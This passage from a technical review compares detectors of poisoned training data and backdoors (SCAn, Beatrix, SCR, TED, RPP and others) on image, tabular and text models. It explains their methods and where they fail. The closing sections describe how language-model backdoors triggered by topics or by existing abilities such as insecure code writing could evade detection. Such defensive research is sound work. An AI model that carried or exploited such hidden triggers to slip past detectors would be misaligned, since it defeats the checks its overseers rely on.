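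The poisoned share of the class also seems to matter. On CIFAR-10, SCAn found the target class in all four attacks with 5 percent poison, but in only one of the eight with 1 or 2 percent. A 1 percent attack puts 500 poisoned images in a class of about 5,000, and by the earlier formula for *J*, SCAn should have trouble detecting such a small group unless it is far from the genuine images. When SCAn found the class, on any of the three datasets, it caught at least 90 percent of the poisoned images with almost no false positives.

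The results for sample-specific triggers reverse those of Ma and colleagues, who found only 8 of 20 target classes when they ran SCAn on the hidden-string attack of Li and colleagues. Here SCAn found the class on all three datasets, while Beatrix caught only 6.3 percent of the poisoned images on CIFAR-100. Beatrix's results also varied greatly between datasets for other triggers. It caught 98.4 percent of poisoned images on CIFAR-10, 2.6 percent on CIFAR-100 and 99.9 percent on Tiny ImageNet for an attack that slightly reduces the number of colours in an image. Beatrix compares each image separately with clean ones, so the number of poisoned images cannot directly explain this variation, but the choice of layer or details of the implementation might.

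Yang and colleagues ran all the comparisons themselves. They used the same default thresholds for SCR on every attack and dataset, but the main text does not say which attacks they used to choose those thresholds. Until somebody else repeats the tests, the weak results for the older detectors are more reliable than the size of SCR's lead.

### Training a network that exposes the trigger

SAM-Beatrix runs Beatrix on a network that the defender has trained differently. Ordinary training looks for weights *w* that give a low loss *L*(*w*). Sharpness-aware minimisation, the "SAM" in the name, looks for weights whose loss stays low even after the most harmful small change *e*:

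$$\min_w \max_{\lVert e\rVert \le r} L(w+e)$$

According to Yang and colleagues, this amplifies the activations related to the backdoor. The Gram entries of a poisoned image should then lie further outside the clean range. The defender has to control training, so the method can be used to clean a dataset but not to check a finished model from a supplier.

The change in training raised Beatrix's average on every dataset, most of all on CIFAR-100, where it went from 37.4 to 68.8 percent. Against TaCT, it roughly doubled the share of poisoned images caught on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. But it made some easy cases harder. On CIFAR-10, Beatrix caught every image with a trigger hidden in its frequency components, while SAM-Beatrix caught 64.4 percent.

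SAM-Beatrix was still the best of the eight baselines on CIFAR-100, but it scored 31 percentage points lower than SCR. It also wrongly flagged about 5 percent of clean images, compared with 0.4 percent for SCR.

### How SCR screens classes

SCR tries to rebuild each image's feature vector from trusted images of the same class. For a feature vector *h* and trusted vectors $h_1, \dots, h_M$, it finds the weights $\alpha_j$ that minimise

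$$\Big\lVert h - \sum_j \alpha_j h_j \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert\alpha\rVert^2$$

The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, so the result is always a mixture of trusted images. The second term discourages mixtures that depend on only a few trusted images. The residual, $r = h - \sum_j \alpha_j h_j$, is the part of $h$ that the mixture can't reproduce.

Suppose the trusted speed-limit signs have feature vectors (4, 3) and (8, 7), and ignore the second term. A sign at (7, 6) is one quarter of the first vector plus three quarters of the second, so its residual is zero. For a stickered sign at (8, 3), the best mixture is (6, 5), which leaves a residual of (2, −2). A genuine close-up at (10, 9) leaves a residual of (2, 2), because no mixture can go beyond the trusted images. Both residuals have a length of 2.83, so length alone can't distinguish the stickered sign from the close-up.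 But if 50 stickered signs all leave residuals near (2, −2), those residuals share a direction.

To look for such a direction, SCR models the residuals of each class as two normal groups, both with the identity matrix as their covariance. One group has its mean fixed at zero. The other has an unknown mean $u_c$, which SCR estimates together with the group's share of the class. Unlike SCAn, SCR does not have to invert a covariance matrix that it has estimated from a small reference set. It then measures the strength of the shift in class *c*, where *d* is the number of features, and compares it with the other classes:

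$$U_c = \frac{\lVert u_c\rVert}{\sqrt d}, \qquad Z_c = \frac{U_c - \operatorname{median}(U)}{\operatorname{MAD}(U)}$$

A small constant replaces the denominator if it is too close to zero. SCR examines a class further if $Z_c$ is above 10.

Suppose ten classes have strengths of 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.12, 0.13, 0.13, 0.14, 0.15, 0.16 and 0.60. The median is 0.13 and the median absolute deviation is 0.015. The last class scores 0.47/0.015 = 31, above SCR's threshold of 10, while the class at 0.16 scores 2. Because SCR leaves out the factor 1.4826, its threshold equals 6.7 on SCAn's scale, slightly below SCAn's 7.39. SCR's score does not flag unusually weak shifts, which SCAn can mistake for poison because it uses an absolute value. *U* also does not automatically grow with the number of images in the class.

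Within a flagged class, SCR scores each image by the length of its residual along $u_c$. If $u_c$ points in the direction of (2, −2), the stickered sign scores 2.83 and the close-up scores 0. To set the threshold, SCR rebuilds each trusted image from the others and scores the residual. With 30 trusted images, the threshold is about 2.5 standard deviations above their mean score.

Yang and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributes. Scoring images by the length of the residual instead of its direction cut the share of poisoned images caught on CIFAR-100 from 99.9 to 16.0 percent. Without the class screen, SCR still caught nearly all poisoned images but wrongly flagged 47 to 63 percent of clean ones. SCR computes the shared direction from the images it inspects, so in a clean class the direction reflects whatever chance pattern those images contain. SCAn's search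 for two groups can also pick up chance patterns in a clean class.

Source-specific triggers were also SCR's worst case for false alarms. On CIFAR-10 it caught 99.8 percent of TaCT's 1,000 poisoned images but also flagged about 2,900 clean images, or 5.9 percent of them, so only about a quarter of the images it flagged were poisoned. Removing clean images did little harm overall. After Yang and colleagues removed the flagged images from CIFAR-10 and retrained, the average attack success rate over all the attacks was 0.5 percent and accuracy was 94.6 percent, compared with 94.9 percent after perfect removal. The loss was larger in the target class, where accuracy was 93.0 percent, compared with 95.3 percent after perfect removal.

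The screen assumes that only one class is a target. Like SCAn's index, it can fail when many classes are poisoned. Yang and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

### Following an image's neighbours through the layers

SCAn, Beatrix and SCR each examine features from a chosen layer. *Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics* (Mo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces TED, a detector that follows an image through many layers. TED keeps a set of clean images from every class. At each layer, it sorts them by distance from the new image and records the rank of the nearest one from the class the network finally predicts.

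For a genuine speed-limit sign, the positions might be 2, 1, 1 and 1 over four layers, because other speed-limit signs are close to it throughout. A stickered stop sign is still close to other stop signs in the early layers, so its nearest speed-limit sign might be 40th, then 35th, then 12th, and 1st only in the last layer. TED uses principal component analysis to learn the usual patterns of positions from clean images, and flags lists that do not fit them. It can therefore flag an image that looks normal in the last layer if its positions in earlier layers are unusual.

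Mo and colleagues tested TED on an attack in which the attacker controls training and the triggers are both source-specific and sample-specific. For each detector, the table first gives the percentage of triggered source-class images it flagged, which are the harmful ones. The second percentage is for triggered images from other classes, which the network still classifies correctly.

| Data | SCAn | Beatrix | TED |
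|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 44.0 / 5.0 | 82.5 / 4.3 | 100 / 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.5 / 5.0 | 90.0 / 46.7 | 100 / 4.0 |
| GTSRB | 99.5 / 5.0 | 100 / 62.6 | 100 / 0.9 |

Mo and colleagues count the triggered images from other classes as benign and conclude that Beatrix's results are unsatisfactory. That seems too harsh, because Beatrix caught most of the harmful images and flagged only 4 to 5 percent of images without a trigger. Many of its other alarms were for images that contained a trigger, and a defender would probably want to know about those too. SCAn did much better on traffic signs, which suit its assumption that all classes vary in the same way.

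The same paper reports SCAn's false-positive rates on TaCT at 95 percent detection and Beatrix's F1 scores on input-aware triggers. These figures are identical to those that the detectors' designers published. Mo and colleagues probably copied them, so they should not count as independent confirmation that the detectors work on these attacks. When TED caught 95 percent of TaCT's triggered images, its false-positive rate was 0.75 percent on CIFAR-10 and 0 on GTSRB, close to SCAn's published rates.

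Le, Zhang and colleagues (2025), including two of the researchers behind TED, developed its successor, *TED++*. They point out that an image's rank in a list of neighbours doesn't show how far away it is. When there are few clean images, a poisoned image can be far from all of them and still have a speed-limit sign as its nearest neighbour. TED++ therefore measures how far apart nearby clean images of a class are at each layer. If the new image is further than that from its nearest neighbour in the predicted class, TED++ gives it the worst possible rank. With five clean images from each of ten classes, a stickered sign that TED ranks 1st at some layer could rank 50th under TED++.

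The table compares the two methods on source-specific triggers, with five clean images per class. AUROC is the chance that a random triggered image gets a higher score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Trigger and data | TED | TED++ |
|---|---|---|
| TaCT, CIFAR-10 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| TaCT, GTSRB | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Source- and sample-specific, CIFAR-10 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Source- and sample-specific, GTSRB | 1.00 | 0.96 |
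| Source- and sample-specific, Tiny ImageNet | 0.76 | 0.79 |

TED++ did better in four of the five cases, but 0.79 on Tiny ImageNet is far from reliable. The figures may also be noisy. When Le and colleagues cut the clean images per class from 20 to 2, TED's AUROC on TaCT for CIFAR-10 rose from 0.74 to 0.89, although it had less information. Le and colleagues did not compare TED++ with SCAn or Beatrix.

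### Suppressing a class's own features

Some detectors work on a trained model without its training data. They search for an input or pattern that the network assigns very strongly to one class, and flag a possible backdoor if one class responds much more strongly than the rest. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* argues that a clean class can also respond strongly because its own features are distinctive, and that this can hide the extra response that a trigger causes in the target class.

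A network that multiplies two features by a set of weights for each class can illustrate the paper's argument. Suppose the clean images of both classes vary only along the direction (1, 1). A clean class has the weights (3, 3). The target class has (3, 1), which is (2, 2) from its own images plus (1, −1) from the trigger. For inputs of length 1, the strongest response equals the length of the weight vector, which is 4.24 for the clean class and 3.16 for the target, so a detector would flag the clean class. If the search uses only inputs perpendicular to (1, 1), the strongest response falls to 0 for the clean class and 1.41 for the target, and the detector would flag the target instead.

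In a real network, enough clean images would cover every direction and leave none to search. The method therefore learns which features the network needs to recognise each class, then penalises but does not forbid search results that resemble them. A defender can add this penalty to existing detectors such as Neural Cleanse. The output is still a suspicious class, so finding the poisoned training images would need another method.

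The paper reports that the penalty made several well-known detectors more sensitive on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet. One test uses an attack that gives triggered images from source classes the target label but leaves the labels of triggered images from other classes unchanged. The paper calls this attack novel and finds it much harder to detect than ordinary poisoning. But the triggered images with unchanged labels serve the same purpose as the cover images that Tang and colleagues described in 2019.

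### When some classes are much larger than others

The classes within CIFAR-10 are all the same size, as are those within CIFAR-100, but a medical dataset may contain a thousand healthy scans for every scan showing cancer. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, studied what happens when an attacker moves images from small classes into a large one. The network already tends to favour the large class, so the attack needs less poison. In one test on handwritten digits, a poisoning rate of 0.3 percent was enough for an attack success rate above 95 percent.

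Class imbalance also made detection harder. Lin and colleagues kept one CIFAR-10 class large, shrank the other nine, and tested ten triggers. The table shows the percentage of poisoned images caught, followed by the percentage of clean images wrongly flagged, both averaged over the triggers.

| Detector | Largest class 2 times the smallest | 100 times the smallest |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 42.6 / 6.5 | 24.0 / 7.6 |
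| Activation clustering | 37.0 / 18.4 | 14.8 / 2.3 |
| TED | 88.0 / 12.3 | 59.9 / 18.5 |
| RPP | 91.2 / 10.8 | 71.3 / 13.2 |

Many detectors rely on class statistics or clusters, which Lin and colleagues argue are unreliable for small classes. Their method, RPP, tests each image separately by adding random noise a few times and recording the largest change in any class's predicted probability each time. A trigger is meant to work reliably, so noise should change the predictions for a poisoned image less. If the changes for three noisy copies of a stickered sign are 0.02, 0.01 and 0.03, the score is 0.02. A genuine sign with changes of 0.35, 0.25 and 0.45 scores 0.35. RPP flags images whose scores are unusually low compared with those of trusted images.

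With 100 trusted images and a nominal error rate of 5 percent, the paper's theorem limits false positives to about 6 percent. The averages in the table are roughly twice that. The theorem assumes that trusted images and clean training images come from the same distribution, which may not be true in practice, for example because the network has already fitted the training images. None of the ten triggers was source-specific. With such a trigger, noise might also weaken the features of the source class, which would make the predictions less stable.

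Lin and colleagues did not test SCAn or Beatrix, but both would probably have difficulties. With a ratio of 100, the large class has 5,000 images and the small ones have 50. By the earlier calculation for one direction, a clean class would have a *J* of about 3,200 if large and 32 if small, so SCAn could flag the large class whether or not it was poisoned. Beatrix avoids this problem but needs clean examples of every class. With a ratio of 200, the small classes would have 25 images each, fewer than the 30 trusted images per class that Ma and colleagues normally used.

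### Tables of data

In *CatBack*, Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025) tested Beatrix on data such as census and bank customer records, where each example is a row of numbers and categories. They poisoned 2 percent of the training data in five datasets and trained three kinds of neural network on each. Beatrix flagged none of the 15 resulting networks.

Most of this test could not have had any other result, although it looks like a severe failure of Gram statistics. With only two classes, the anomaly index is always 0.67. The paper reports its natural logarithm, −0.394, and 12 of the 15 scores have this value. On the census data, which has two classes, the underlying discrepancy ranged from 14.6 to 74.0 between networks, but the index stayed the same. The paper's Neural Cleanse results have the same problem, and most are also close to 0.67 for both poisoned and clean models.

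The forest-cover dataset is a fairer test because it has more than two classes. Beatrix's index there was between 0.67 and 1.12 for the three networks, far below the threshold of 7.39, so it missed the poisoned class. But this result covers only one dataset and one attack. Tajalli and colleagues used Beatrix only to look for a suspicious class. Scoring individual rows, as Ma and colleagues did for their two-class text data, would have been more informative.

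Other results suggest that the attack is hard to detect. Spectral signatures, which does not compare classes, failed in more than 75 percent of cases even under the conditions that Tajalli and colleagues considered least favourable to the attacker. Isolation Forest, a general outlier detector, found none of the 520 poisoned rows in the census data.

### Text and language models

Text classifiers often have only two classes, but TED can still be applied to them because it does not need an anomaly index over classes. Mo and colleagues tested it on networks that label tweets as toxic or harmless, with single words as triggers. In two attacks, TED caught 92 and 95 percent of triggered tweets and wrongly flagged 21 and 19 percent of ordinary ones. STRIP caught about 95 percent of triggered tweets in both attacks, but wrongly flagged 66 and 49 percent of ordinary ones.

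A language model that writes free text has no fixed list of classes. A defender could treat all trusted prompts as a single group, but would then have no other groups from which to calculate a median. The ordinary variation within the group would also include every subject and style of writing. The closest equivalent of SCAn's measurement is the Mahalanobis distance between a new prompt's features and those of the trusted prompts. This distance can expose a trigger only if the trigger moves the features outside the group's wide ordinary variation. A trigger can be an odd phrase, a combination of phrases or a topic. Topics are an ordinary part of language, so a topic used as a trigger is less likely to produce unusual features.

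Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, object to all methods based on internal features, because an attacker can make a model's harmful behaviour produce normal-looking activations. They report that these methods fail on such models, while their own method has an AUROC of at least 0.98 across the types of language-model backdoor they tested. On images, they used BackdoorBench and a score that rewards a lower attack success rate and penalises lost accuracy. Their method averaged 0.93 over seven attacks and four datasets, and the next best method averaged 0.83.

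Their method repeatedly makes small changes to the model's weights and records how the loss changes for the new input and for each trusted example. If two inputs depend on the same weights, their losses should rise and fall together. A low correlation with the trusted examples suggests that the model reached its output for the new input in some other way. The method doesn't need classes or a covariance matrix of features, although for images it works better if the defender groups the trusted examples by class.

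Some changes to a model's weights quickly damage its performance on trusted examples, and others hardly affect it. Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that a hidden backdoor must rely mainly on the second kind, because otherwise it would reduce ordinary accuracy and a user would notice. If a triggered input and a trusted one depend on entirely separate directions of change in the weights, the correlation between their losses is approximately zero.

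But a backdoor can rely partly on mechanisms the model already has. For example, a language model may already be able to write insecure code, and the trigger might only switch that ability on. The model would then use the same circuits as it does for ordinary prompts that ask for such code. The features at that stage might have normal means, covariances and Gram matrices, and the losses might correlate with those of trusted examples that use the same circuits. Only the switch itself would be unusual, and a detector that uses features from one later layer could miss it.
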